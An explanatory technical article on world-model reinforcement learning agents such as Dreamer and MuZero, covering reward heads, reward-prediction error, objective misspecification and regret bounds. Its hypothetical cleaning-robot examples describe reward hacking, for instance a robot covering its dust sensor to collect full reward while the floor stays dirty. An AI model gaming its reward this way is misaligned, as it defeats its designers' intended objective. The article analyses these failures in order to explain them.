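# Reward-prediction error and objective misspecification in world-model agents

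## What do Dreamer and MuZero learn, and where can they go wrong?

A world-model agent is a computer program that learns to predict what its actions will lead to and uses those predictions to decide what to do. The part that predicts, the *world model*, usually consists of neural networks that learn from the agent's past experience. MuZero and Dreamer are the standard examples. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) reported that MuZero achieved superhuman play in three board games and record scores on Atari video games without being given the rules. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran the third generation of Dreamer with one fixed configuration on more than 150 tasks, from controlling simulated robots to playing Minecraft.

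Both agents predict what happens next and how much reward follows, and either prediction can be wrong. The reward itself may also be the wrong thing to pursue, which is a fault outside the model.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Dreamer and MuZero are reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to increase a numerical score. At each time step, the environment is in some *state*. The agent picks an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state includes the robot's position, its battery charge and where the dust lies. The actions are motor commands, and the reward might be one point per gram of dust picked up. Often the agent receives only an *observation*, such as a camera image, and must infer the state from it. A *policy* is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for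 each action, to every state.

The agent tries to maximise the *return*, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Dreamer uses 0.997, and so does MuZero in Atari games. At that setting, a point 100 steps away counts for about 0.74 of a point now, and a point 1,000 steps away for about 0.05. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) defines the *value* of a state under a policy as the expected return from following that policy from that state. A state, such as the doorway to a dusty room, can give no reward and still have a high value.

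An agent can use a learned model to look ahead before each move, as MuZero does, or to practise between moves. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, calls the second approach background planning and uses Dreamer as its example.

### Dreamer: a model to practise in

Dreamer 3 consists of a world model, a *critic* that estimates values and an *actor* that holds the policy. All three learn at the same time, while the agent acts. The world model trains on sequences from a replay buffer, which stores the agent's observations, actions and rewards.

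At each step, an encoder compresses the observation into a short code, $z_t$. A sequence model updates a memory, $h_t$, from the previous memory, code and action. The memory and code together form the model state. A dynamics predictor predicts the code from the memory alone, and the model can use this prediction in place of the encoder's code to generate whole trajectories without observations. Three more networks, or *heads*, take the model state as input. The decoder reconstructs the observation, the reward head predicts the reward, and the continuation head predicts whether the episode continues.

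| Part | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics predictor and sequence model | The encoder's code for the real observation | KL divergence, weight 1 |
| Encoder | The dynamics predictor's guess, plus whatever the three heads need | KL divergence, weight 0.1, plus the heads' losses |
| Decoder | The observation | Squared reconstruction error |
| Reward head | The reward in the replay buffer | Cross-entropy on a two-hot target |
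| Continuation head | The continue-or-stop flag in the buffer | Logistic regression |
| Critic | The λ-return (below) | Cross-entropy on a two-hot target |
| Actor | None; it favours actions that beat the critic's estimate | Policy gradient with a bonus for randomness |

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Dreamer's loss includes it twice, for the same pair of distributions. The first term trains only the predictor, so that its predictions match the codes. The second trains only the encoder, with a tenth of the weight, so that the codes become easier to predict. The encoder could minimize both terms by discarding information, since a code that carries none is trivial to predict. To prevent this, Hafner and colleagues switch both terms off once they fall below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so that only the heads' losses then train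 the model.

Dreamer depends heavily on its decoder, even though the actor never uses the reconstructed images. In the preprint of the same work, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) blocked one learning signal at a time from shaping the codes, across 14 tasks. Performance depended mainly on reconstruction and much less on reward and value prediction. Not all world models need reconstruction. In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) dropped the reconstruction loss, trained the model to predict values and past actions instead, and matched Dreamer on a benchmark of 26 Atari games with two hours of play each.

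The reward head needs a closer look. Rewards differ in size by orders of magnitude between tasks, and a squared error on large rewards can make training diverge. Dreamer's remedy starts from a squashing function and its inverse:

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1), \qquad \text{symexp}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,(e^{|x|}-1)$$

Symlog barely changes small numbers and compresses large ones of either sign. For example, 0.1 becomes 0.095, and 1,000 becomes 6.9. The reward head outputs probabilities over fixed bins from symexp(−20) to symexp(+20), or roughly ±485 million. The bins are close together near zero and farther apart at larger values of either sign. The predicted reward is the average of the bin positions, weighted by their probabilities.

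For training, Dreamer turns the reward from the buffer into a *two-hot* vector, which is zero everywhere except at the two nearest bins. Those two share a total weight of 1 according to closeness. If neighbouring bins stood at 0 and 2, a reward of 0.5 would put 0.75 on the first and 0.25 on the second. Cross-entropy then penalises the head for giving those bins low probability. This loss depends only on probabilities, so the size of the reward does not set the size of the correction. When the same model state sometimes pays and sometimes does not, the best-fitting output averages to the mean reward. (Papers call this output symexp two-hot or symlog two-hot. One sentence of the Dreamer 3 paper assigns the reward head a squared error instead, but the paper's closing account of the method gives the two-hot loss.)

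Actor and critic learn by *training in imagination*. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, define this as training a policy on trajectories that a learned dynamics model generates and a learned reward model scores, without consulting the environment during the update. Dreamer starts each trajectory from a real observation in the buffer. The actor picks an action, the model produces the next state, and the cycle repeats up to a horizon of 16 steps. The heads attach a reward and a continuation flag to every state. The critic's estimate at the last state stands in for everything beyond the horizon. A recursive formula, the *λ-return*, combines these numbers. In the indexing of Burchi and Timofte, with G for the return, it reads:

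$$\hat G_t = \hat r_{t+1} + \gamma\, \hat c_{t+1}\left[(1-\lambda)\, v(\hat s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, \hat G_{t+1}\right]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\hat c$ the continuation flag and $v$ the critic's estimate. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the formula relies on further predicted rewards rather than on the critic. The critic learns to predict $\hat G_t$. The actor raises the probability of actions whose λ-return exceeds the critic's estimate and lowers that of the rest. In the real environment, Dreamer samples actions from the actor, with no lookahead.

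Every reward in that formula is a prediction. Real rewards influence the actor only through the reward head, which is trained on them, and through the critic. The critic also trains on real sequences from the buffer, with their real rewards, at a weight of 0.3. Hafner and colleagues added this training for environments where rewards are hard to predict. They also found that a randomly initialised reward head can start out predicting large rewards that the environment never gave, which delays learning. Initialising the head's output weights to zero fixed most of this problem.

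### What Dreamer 4 changed

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, still had the agent practise inside a model but replaced most of the rest of the method. Training now runs in three phases.

1. A *tokenizer* learns to compress video frames and then stays frozen. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier frames and actions. Its training objective, *shortcut forcing*, teaches it to turn noise into a new frame in four passes, where typical diffusion models need 64 or more.
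2. The designers add a policy head, which imitates the human players in the data, and a reward head. The reward head keeps the two-hot output and predicts the current reward together with those of the next eight steps.
3. The policy head and a new value head train in imagination while the transformer stays fixed. The policy loss uses only whether an imagined return beat the value estimate, and ignores by how much. A penalty keeps the policy close to the frozen imitation policy.

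The whole procedure runs offline, on 2,541 hours of Minecraft play by paid contractors. Hafner and colleagues turned the in-game events logged in this dataset into yes-or-no rewards for 20 tasks. In 1,000 test episodes of an hour each, the agent made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found a diamond without practice in the game.

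Errors in the reward head can persist longer when training is offline. If a Dreamer 3 policy pursues a reward that the reward head wrongly predicts, the agent acts in the game, receives nothing, and the reward head trains on that experience. Dreamer 4 gets no such correction, because its policy does not act in the game until evaluation. As a precaution, its dynamics loss excludes the half of the training sequences that show players completing a task "to avoid optimistic generations", since a dynamics model trained on too many successes would predict success too often.

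### MuZero: a model to search in

MuZero's model consists of three functions. The *representation function* turns recent observations (the last 32 frames in Atari) into a hidden state. The *dynamics function*, which includes the reward head, takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value.

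Before each move, MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures from the current state. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation follows a path down the tree, favouring actions with a high average result so far, a high probability under the policy output, or few earlier visits. At the edge of the tree, the dynamics function adds one new state and the prediction function evaluates it. The search then adds the predicted rewards along the path to the discounted value of the new state, and uses the total to update the averages back to the root. MuZero chooses its move from the search policy, which is each action's share of the visits.

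For training, MuZero takes a stretch of real experience, encodes the first observation, and unrolls the dynamics function for K = 5 steps along the actions that the agent really took. At every step it compares three outputs with three targets:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^k)\right] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The reward output $r$ should match $u$, the environment's actual reward. The value output $v$ should match $z$, which in Atari is ten steps of real rewards plus the search's value estimate at the end of those steps. The policy output $p$ should match $\pi$, the search policy. The last term discourages large network weights. In Atari, the reward and value losses are cross-entropies over 601 bins, with the same two-hot scheme as Dreamer but a different squashing function. MuZero's policy thus learns to copy search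 results, whereas Dreamer's actor learns from imagined returns.

MuZero has no decoder, and its loss doesn't require the hidden state to reconstruct the observation or resemble the true state of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues say this leaves the agent free to invent whatever rules of the game help it plan best. Model capacity goes to what matters for the score, but wrong predictions of events become hard to observe directly. Jinke He and colleagues trained MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, and found that the model predicted returns less accurately the more a policy differed from the one that had gathered the data.

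Go, chess and shogi give no reward until the end, when a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore omitted the reward loss for these games and trained the value output directly on the final result. MuZero has no trained reward head in these games, so if it misjudges a position, the error is in its values, its policy or its dynamics.

### Three reward functions and three errors

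Three reward functions need separate names. The *intended objective*, $R^*$, is what the designers want, written as a reward function; the agent never observes it. The *given reward*, $R$, is the signal the agent receives during training. The *predicted reward*, $\hat R$, is the agent's learned estimate of the given reward. Notation in the literature varies. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) writes R* for the environment's reward function, which is $R$ here. Timor and colleagues have symbols for the given and predicted rewards but none for an intended objective.

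A *dynamics error* is a difference between the next state the model predicts and the one that occurs. For example, the vacuum cleaner's model predicts that the robot can pass under a sofa, but the robot gets stuck there. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) reports such errors in a model built on the Dreamer 4 recipe. In the model's predictions of the video game Pong, the ball teleported back into play after a score. In a random environment, a dynamics error is a difference between the predicted and actual probabilities of the next state. A model that gives each face of a fair die a one-in-six chance therefore makes no dynamics error when a four comes up.

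A *reward-prediction error* is a difference between the reward an agent predicts and the reward it receives. For example, the vacuum cleaner's reward head predicts a point for crossing a dark patch of carpet, but the dust sensor registers nothing, so it receives no point.

*Objective misspecification* is a difference between the given reward $R$ and the intended objective $R^*$ that changes which behaviour is best. For example, if the designers want a clean floor but reward the agent for each gram of dust it collects, the best policy under $R$ is to tip the dust out and collect it again. Doubling every reward also makes $R$ differ from $R^*$, but it isn't misspecification because the best policy stays the same.

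A faulty reward channel is a form of objective misspecification. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward differs from the true reward because of sensor errors or software bugs. Such an agent may come to prefer a state in which a broken sensor reports the maximum reward. The corrupted number is the given reward because it is the one the agent receives during training, so a reward head that reproduces it perfectly has a reward-prediction error of zero. The loss functions of Dreamer and MuZero compare predicted rewards with received ones, and none of them includes the true reward $R^*$.

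The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) defines dynamics error more broadly, as a wrong prediction of the next state, observation, reward or cost. One reason to group these errors is that state and reward errors combine during imagination. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* splits the reward error on an imagined trajectory into the reward model's own inaccuracy and the error caused by evaluating wrong states.

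The narrower terms are still useful because one error can be common where the other is rare. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) took 512 trajectories that a language agent had produced in a simulated environment and replayed the same actions in the real, executable one. The clickable options differed from the simulated ones in 456 trajectories, but the final label, success or failure, changed in only 11 (seven false successes and four false failures). This agreement is somewhat overstated, since 194 trajectories had no final score from the simulator and counted as failures by default. Even so, wrong states were many times more common than wrong rewards.

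The distinction also separates two ways of gaming a score. *Model exploitation* is behaviour that scores well only because the learned model is wrong. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that increases the given reward but does worse on the intended objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal theory of both.

### The other "reward prediction error"

Neuroscientists use almost the same phrase for a different quantity. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, defines it in the simplest case as the received reward minus the predicted reward. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than predicted, fire less when it is worse, and do not respond when it comes exactly as predicted. So far this resembles the error of a reward head. The form that matters for learning over time, however, concerns value. *Striatal Dopamine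 Signals and Reward Learning* gives the standard formula, also known as the *temporal-difference error*:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here $V_t$ is the value of the current state and $V_{t+1}$ is the value of the next state. δ measures how much better or worse prospects are than the last estimate, and learning changes $V_t$ by a fraction of δ.

Either the reward-prediction error or the TD error δ can be zero when the other is not. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the vacuum cleaner is in a hallway that it values at 5. It opens a door onto a filthy room that it values at 10. The reward for opening the door is 0 and the reward head predicted 0, so the reward-prediction error is 0, but δ is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. Now suppose the robot picks up the last gram of dust in the house, from a state it correctly values at 1. The reward is 1 and no more reward follows, so δ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the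 reward head had predicted 0 for that step, its error would be 1.

Dreamer has both a temporal-difference error in its critic and a prediction error in its reward head. The critic learns from differences between successive value estimates, and in imagination the reward term in those differences is the predicted reward. The critic's error can therefore fall to zero while the reward head is wrong. The critic has then learned accurate values for rewards that the environment does not give.

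## How much does each error cost?

The harm an error does is how much worse the agent performs, judged by the intended objective, than the best policy would. Theorists call this shortfall the *regret*. It can be split into a part due to the given reward and a part due to the model, and the model's part can be traced to dynamics errors and reward-prediction errors.

### Three scores for the same policy

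Any policy $\pi$ has three scores. $J_*(\pi)$ is its expected discounted return in the real environment under the intended objective $R^*$. $J_R(\pi)$ is its expected return in the same environment under the given reward $R$. $\hat J(\pi)$ is its imagined return, with both states and rewards supplied by the model. The agent can compute $\hat J$ and can sample $J_R$ by acting, but it has no access to $J_*$.

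Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest $J_*$, and $\hat\pi$ the policy with the highest $\hat J$, which is the one the agent chooses. The regret is $J_*(\pi^*) - J_*(\hat\pi)$. Adding and subtracting the other scores of both policies gives:

$$\begin{aligned}
J_*(\pi^*) - J_*(\hat\pi) ={}& [J_*(\pi^*) - J_R(\pi^*)] + [J_R(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)] \\
&+ [\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)] \\
&+ [\hat J(\hat\pi) - J_R(\hat\pi)] + [J_R(\hat\pi) - J_*(\hat\pi)]
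\end{aligned}$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest imagined return of all policies. Of the other four, the outer two compare the intended objective with the given reward, and the inner two compare the given reward with the model. Write $G_{\text{spec}}$ for the largest difference between $J_*$ and $J_R$ over all policies, and $G_{\text{model}}$ for the largest difference between $J_R$ and $\hat J$. Then:

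$$\text{regret} \le 2\,(G_{\text{spec}} + G_{\text{model}})$$

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the same argument for an agent with only one true reward function, whose regret is at most twice the model gap. The second reward function adds the outer pair of brackets. The factor of two arises because a model can underestimate the best policy's return and overestimate the chosen policy's return at the same time. The bound also assumes that the agent finds the policy with the highest imagined return. If training stops at a policy whose imagined return is δ lower, the regret can be larger by δ.

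The agent can measure $\hat J(\hat\pi) - J_R(\hat\pi)$, the return gap of the chosen policy, by running that policy. Measuring $J_R(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)$ would require running the best policy, which the agent has not found.

### From one-step errors to whole returns

$G_{\text{model}}$ concerns whole returns, but a model makes its errors one step at a time. A result that connects the two is known as a *simulation lemma*. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original for environments with a finite number N of states. Suppose that a model has every expected reward and every transition probability right to within α. Its estimate of any policy's return is then off by at most ε, provided that α is of the order of

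$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{N\,T\,G_{\max}}\right)^2$$

where T is the number of steps that matter at the given discount and $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible return over T steps. This is a severe demand. With 100 states, a discount of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, returns can reach 10. To keep the error below 1, the constants in the proof require an α far below one in a billion. Kearns and Singh only needed the requirement to grow polynomially, and did not try to make it tight. Their single tolerance α covers rewards and transitions alike, so the lemma gives no separate price for each.

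The version that Lobel and Parr start from does separate them. For rewards between 0 and 1, the size of any policy's return gap is at most:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\epsilon_R + \frac{q}{1-\gamma}\right), \qquad\text{where } q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_T$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in expected reward, and $\epsilon_T$ is the largest error in the next-state distribution, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual probabilities. At a discount of 0.9, the coefficients of $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_T$ are 10 and 45. A wrong reward affects the return only at the step where it occurs, but a wrong transition puts the imagined agent in the wrong state, so every later reward may also be wrong.

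Lobel and Parr show that the transition term is much too large when the discount is close to 1. The usual proof adds newly misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and imagined state distributions still overlap. Their bound is the older one divided by $1 + q/(1-\gamma)$, so it is less than half as large when $q$ exceeds $1-\gamma$.

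With Dreamer's discount of 0.997, no return can exceed 333. For a model that predicts rewards perfectly but misplaces 1% of the probability at each step ($\epsilon_T = 0.02$), the older bound on the error is 1,108, which is uninformative because returns can't differ by that much. The new bound is 256.

No general bound can be lower than that, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. The real agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, but in the model each step has a 1% chance of moving it permanently to a state that gives no reward. The real return is 333 and the imagined return is 77, so an error that is hard to see in any single prediction can remove about three quarters of the return. The conditions are symmetric, so the reverse is also possible. A model may predict that a robot will run forever when the real robot has a 1% chance per step of getting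 permanently stuck.

### Lemma 1: distances instead of probabilities

Differences in probability are a poor measure of error for many neural world models, such as those that output a single next state and train on its distance from the real one. If such a model predicts that a ball will land one millimetre from where it does, it has put all its probability on the wrong state. Its training loss can be small, but $\epsilon_T$ takes its maximum value of 2. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) makes this point. The small loss does guarantee accurate returns if nearby states have similar values.

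Lemma 1 of Timor and colleagues relies on smoothness from the start. It has four assumptions:

- The environment and the model are deterministic and start from the same state.
- The real dynamics, the given reward and the policy are *Lipschitz*: a small change in the input changes the output by at most a constant multiple. The constants are $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$.
- With κ (kappa) short for $L_f(1+L_\pi)$, the product γκ is below 1.
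- $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$, the distance between the predicted and real next state, and $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$, the difference between predicted and given reward, are worst cases over all states and actions.

The size of a policy's return gap is then at most:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + \frac{\gamma\,(1+L_\pi)\,L_r}{1-\gamma\kappa}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\right]$$

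The proof compares a real and an imagined trajectory step by step. At each step, the model adds a new error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$. The existing distance between the trajectories is also multiplied by at most κ, because the policy reacts to the wrong state and the dynamics then act on both the state and the action. The difference in reward at each step consists of the change in the given reward between the real and the imagined state, which is at most $L_r(1+L_\pi)$ times the distance between them, and the reward head's error at the imagined state. Discounting these differences and summing them over all steps gives the two terms.

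For example, let γ = 0.9, $L_r = 1$ and $L_f = L_\pi = 0.5$. The carry-over factor κ is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so the two trajectories never drift more than four times $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ apart. The coefficients are:

$$\frac{1}{0.1} = 10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.9 \times 1 \times 1.5}{0.1 \times (1 - 0.675)} \approx 41.5$$

Reward-prediction errors and dynamics errors have different units, so the fourfold difference between their coefficients doesn't mean that dynamics errors are four times as harmful. $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ is in points and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is a distance. If the designers measure states and actions in centimetres instead of metres, $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ becomes a hundred times larger and $L_r$ a hundred times smaller. The effect of the horizon doesn't depend on the units. Raising the discount to 0.997 multiplies the reward coefficient by 33, to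 333, and the dynamics coefficient by nearly 48, to about 1,976.

Without discounting, the contrast is plainer. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* gives a bound for H imagined steps when the distance carries over unchanged:

$$\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,L_r\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}} + H\,\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$$

At H = 5, the coefficients are $10L_r$ and 5. At Dreamer's horizon of 16, they are $120L_r$ and 16. If the carry-over factor exceeds 1, the drift grows geometrically. With a factor of 1.5, an error of one millimetre per step can become 87 centimetres after 15 steps. Lemma 1's third assumption excludes such cases. At a discount of 0.997, it requires that the environment and policy together barely amplify small differences, which is a demanding condition for a robot that can trip.

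Timor and colleagues conclude from the lemma that designers should look for representations in which the learned dynamics and reward have low Lipschitz constants. However, the proof uses the constants of the real dynamics and the given reward, which smoothing the model does not change. The calculation in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* uses the learned functions' constants, so it supports the advice better. It also measures the reward head's error at the real states instead of the imagined ones. The same return gap can therefore be split in two ways, depending on where the proof evaluates the reward head.

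### The price of a wrong reward function

The misspecification gap is simpler. $J_*$ and $J_R$ score the same real trajectories, so no drift in states comes between them. If $R$ and $R^*$ differ by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{spec}}$ at every step, their returns differ by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{spec}}/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount of 0.9 the coefficient is 10, the same as for a reward-prediction error. With the numbers above, the whole bound is:

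$$\text{regret} \le 20\,\varepsilon_{\text{spec}} + 20\,\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + 83\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

(Lemma 1 covers only policies with the stated $L_\pi$, so $\pi^*$ here has to be the best policy of that smoothness.)

Both reward terms can reach their limits. Suppose the designers value sweeping at 1 point per step and driving in circles at 0, but the robot predicts 0.5 for both. It may then drive in circles forever, losing 1 point per step and 10 in total after discounting, which equals the limit of 20 × 0.5. The loss is the same whether the given reward is correct and the reward head wrongly predicts 0.5 for both, or the given reward is itself 0.5 for both and the head reproduces it.

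The robot can detect a fault in the head, because it predicts 0.5, receives 0, and has an error to train on. If the given reward is at fault, the robot predicts 0.5 and receives 0.5, so it has no error to train on.

The misspecification term can also be large when nothing is wrong. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it creates a gap as large as the original rewards. The maximum difference between two reward functions therefore gives an upper bound on the damage, but a large difference doesn't show that there is any.

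### How close the bounds come to real losses

Timor and colleagues tested Lemma 1 on 525 configurations, each with an environment, a policy and a deliberately perturbed model. In 150 of them they built the dynamics and reward to satisfy the assumptions. The other 375 were linear control problems with a quadratic reward, which is smooth enough only within a limited region. The bound held in every configuration, but it was usually far too high. At the median, it exceeded the real gap about 286-fold on the synthetic problems and about 29-fold on the control problems. A few cases came within 0.1% of the bound, and in a sizeable minority of the synthetic ones the gap was more than half of it. So the lemma is a correct worst case and a poor forecast. Its use is in showing what the loss depends on. (Timor and colleagues also apply it to dividing a data budget between dynamics and reward samples,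 and study noisy rewards separately.)

The bound is loose partly because it takes the worst case over all states. A robot that never enters the cellar loses nothing by having a bad model of it. Jiang's form of the simulation lemma therefore averages the transition error over the states the policy visits.

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, go further and give an exact breakdown. They trained teams of agents in imagination to earn reward while keeping a *cost*, such as the number of soldiers lost in a StarCraft battle, below a limit. The model predicts cost with a cost head, which works like a reward head, so the mathematics is the same. Over $H$ imagined steps, the real cost minus the imagined cost equals

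$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\big(B_c(t) + \gamma B_V(t)\big)$$

$B_c$ is the cost head's average error on the states that the real system visits. $B_V$ is the average change in the model's estimate of the remaining cost caused by errors in the predicted next state. Errors with opposite signs cancel. If the learner cuts each imagined trajectory short and lets a critic estimate the rest, as Dreamer does, the critic's error at the cut-off adds another term.

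From this breakdown Shmueli and Shperberg derive a bound for their settings (a discount of 0.99 and 14 imagined steps) of

$$13.1\,\epsilon_c + 83.2\,c_{\max}\,\epsilon_P$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the cost head's error, $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost per step, and $\epsilon_P$ is the share of probability that the model misplaces. The largest gap that any model could produce is 13.1 $c_{\max}$, so the bound is empty once $\epsilon_P$ exceeds 0.16. On a simulated running robot, the training logs could show only that each agent's transition error was below about 0.73. The bound could not certify anything.

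Compared with the average cost of real episodes, the model's imagined cost was too low in 17 of 18 runs. The shortfall was 33% of the real cost in a battle of eight marines against eight, and 35% on the running robot in the main setting. In the battle, the cost head's error was under 1% of the real cost, while the error from predicted next states was much larger and had the right sign to explain the gap. On the robot, the two estimated errors added up to only about a tenth of the average gap, and the three runs varied widely, so the cause remains unclear.

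The shortfall affected behaviour. The agents' training objective subtracts a weighted cost, and the weight rises whenever cost exceeds the limit. The running robot finished with an average cost of 87, against a limit of 25, when Shmueli and Shperberg set this weight from imagined cost, and 10 when they set it from the cost of real episodes. Each average comes from three runs, and the first has a standard deviation of 75, but the difference is in the direction expected from a model that underestimates cost.

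The errors in these bounds all differ from the loss that an agent minimises in training, and a low loss can be misleading. Jiang gives an example for a simplified version of MuZero's reward loss, which unrolls the model along recorded actions and compares only rewards. After the first move, the environment is in state A or state C with equal probability. The reward is 1 for "left" in A and "right" in C, and 0 otherwise. A wrong model predicts a state B, where either action gives a reward of 0.5. On data from random actions, the wrong model has an average squared error of 1/4. The true model has an error of 1/2, because it draws A or C at random and half the time draws the state that did not occur. Yet an agent that observes the state before acting can get a reward of 1 every time, while the wrong model values that policy at 0.5. In deterministic environments, the true model does have the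 lowest loss given unlimited data, though Jiang shows that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

### One plan that fails for three reasons

A cleaning robot can sweep the hallway, which is worth 10 by all three scores. A second plan has an imagined return of 15 but a true worth of 0. The robot picks the second plan, so the designers lose the 10 they would have gained from sweeping. The second plan can fail in three ways.

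The robot plans to clean the dusty study. Its model predicts that the study door is open, but the door is locked, and the robot spends its time bumping into it. The reward head correctly predicted a reward of 15 for cleaning the study, but the robot never gets there. At the door, the head correctly predicts zero reward.

A robot with an inaccurate reward head plans to drive over a dark rug, and it gets there just as its world model predicted. The reward head predicted 15 points for collecting dust, but the rug is clean, so the robot receives 0.

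The robot plans to park with its dust sensor under the hem of a curtain. The sensor measures dust by how much light the dust blocks, and the hem blocks all of the light, so the sensor registers the hem as dust. The robot predicts 15 points and receives 15, but the floor stays just as dirty.

| Fault | State error | Reward error on real states | Imagined return | Return received | Return gap | True loss |
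|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door | Yes | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Wrong reward head | No | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Covered sensor | No | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 10 |

The five brackets from the start of the section add up to the loss in each case. The two for sweeping, the best policy, are zero, and the middle one is 10 − 15 = −5. With the door and the rug, the return gap contributes 15. With the sensor, the return gap is zero, and the difference between the given reward and the intended objective contributes 15. The loss is therefore 10 in every case, while the general bound, twice the largest gap, would allow a loss of 30.

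The locked door also shows the limits of Lemma 1. A latch a few millimetres out of place reduces 15 points to 0, so the dynamics are not smooth at the door and no moderate $L_f$ satisfies the lemma's assumption. The general bound, $2\,(G_{\text{spec}} + G_{\text{model}})$, still applies because it does not assume smoothness.

The three faults cause equal losses on a single day but not over a hundred days, at least for a robot that learns as it goes. Suppose one failure is enough to correct the model. The robot tries the door or the rug once, loses 10, and sweeps from then on. Under the curtain it has nothing to correct, so it goes back every day and loses 1,000 in total.

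### Good plans that the agent never tries

In the example, the model overestimated the reward. Now suppose that cleaning the kitchen is worth 20 and would earn a reward of 20, but the reward head predicts only 5, so the robot sweeps the hallway for a reward of 10 instead. The designers again lose 10, but the loss now comes from the bracket $J_R(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)$, which is 15.

Nothing in the robot's experience reveals the mistake. It predicted 10 for sweeping and received 10. The states, rewards and return all matched its predictions, as they did under the curtain. The head's error concerns a kitchen that the robot does not visit, so the replay buffer has no example to correct it. An underestimate keeps the agent away from the evidence that would correct it, whereas an overestimate draws the agent towards that evidence.

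Choosing the plan with the highest prediction also makes overestimates more common among chosen plans than among plans in general. Suppose the robot has ten other plans, each truly worth 8, and the model is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low on each. The errors average zero, but there is a 99.9% chance that the model predicts 13 for at least one plan, which the robot will then prefer to sweeping. It receives 8, for a return gap of 5 and a loss of 2. An agent that keeps learning will try the overrated plans one by one and lower its estimates of them, but its estimates of the underrated plans will stay too low.

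Kearns and Singh's algorithm, E³ (for "Explicit Explore or Exploit"), is designed to avoid this problem. It counts a state as known only after the agent has tried every action there many times. Its model merges all other states into one unknown state, and it computes two plans. The first maximizes reward within the known states. The second maximizes the chance of reaching the unknown state, by giving that state the maximum reward and every other state none. Kearns and Singh prove that either the known states already allow a nearly optimal return or the agent has a reasonable chance of leaving them within T steps. A robot running E³ would therefore go and check the kitchen rather than dismiss it on a guess, unless it already had a nearly optimal plan.

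That guarantee depends on returning to the same state many times, and Kearns and Singh left environments too large for this to future work. An agent that sees camera images hardly ever meets the same input twice. Dreamer's actor gets a bonus for randomness, so it sometimes tries actions it rates poorly. This helps if the kitchen is one action away, but if getting there takes a specific sequence of ten actions, an agent choosing randomly among four actions at each step succeeds about once in a million attempts. For an agent that trains offline, like Dreamer 4, underestimates and overestimates last equally long.

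## What happens when the model mispredicts events?

A dynamics error on a single step is often too small to matter, but it grows when the model predicts later steps from the wrong state. It also matters more when the agent optimises, because the actions that look best in the model tend to be the ones whose results the model overestimates.

### How small errors compound

In training, a world model works mostly from real inputs: it receives what happened up to a given moment and predicts the next step. In imagination, only the starting point is real, and each prediction becomes the input to the next. (MuZero's five-step unrolls cover part of this in training.)

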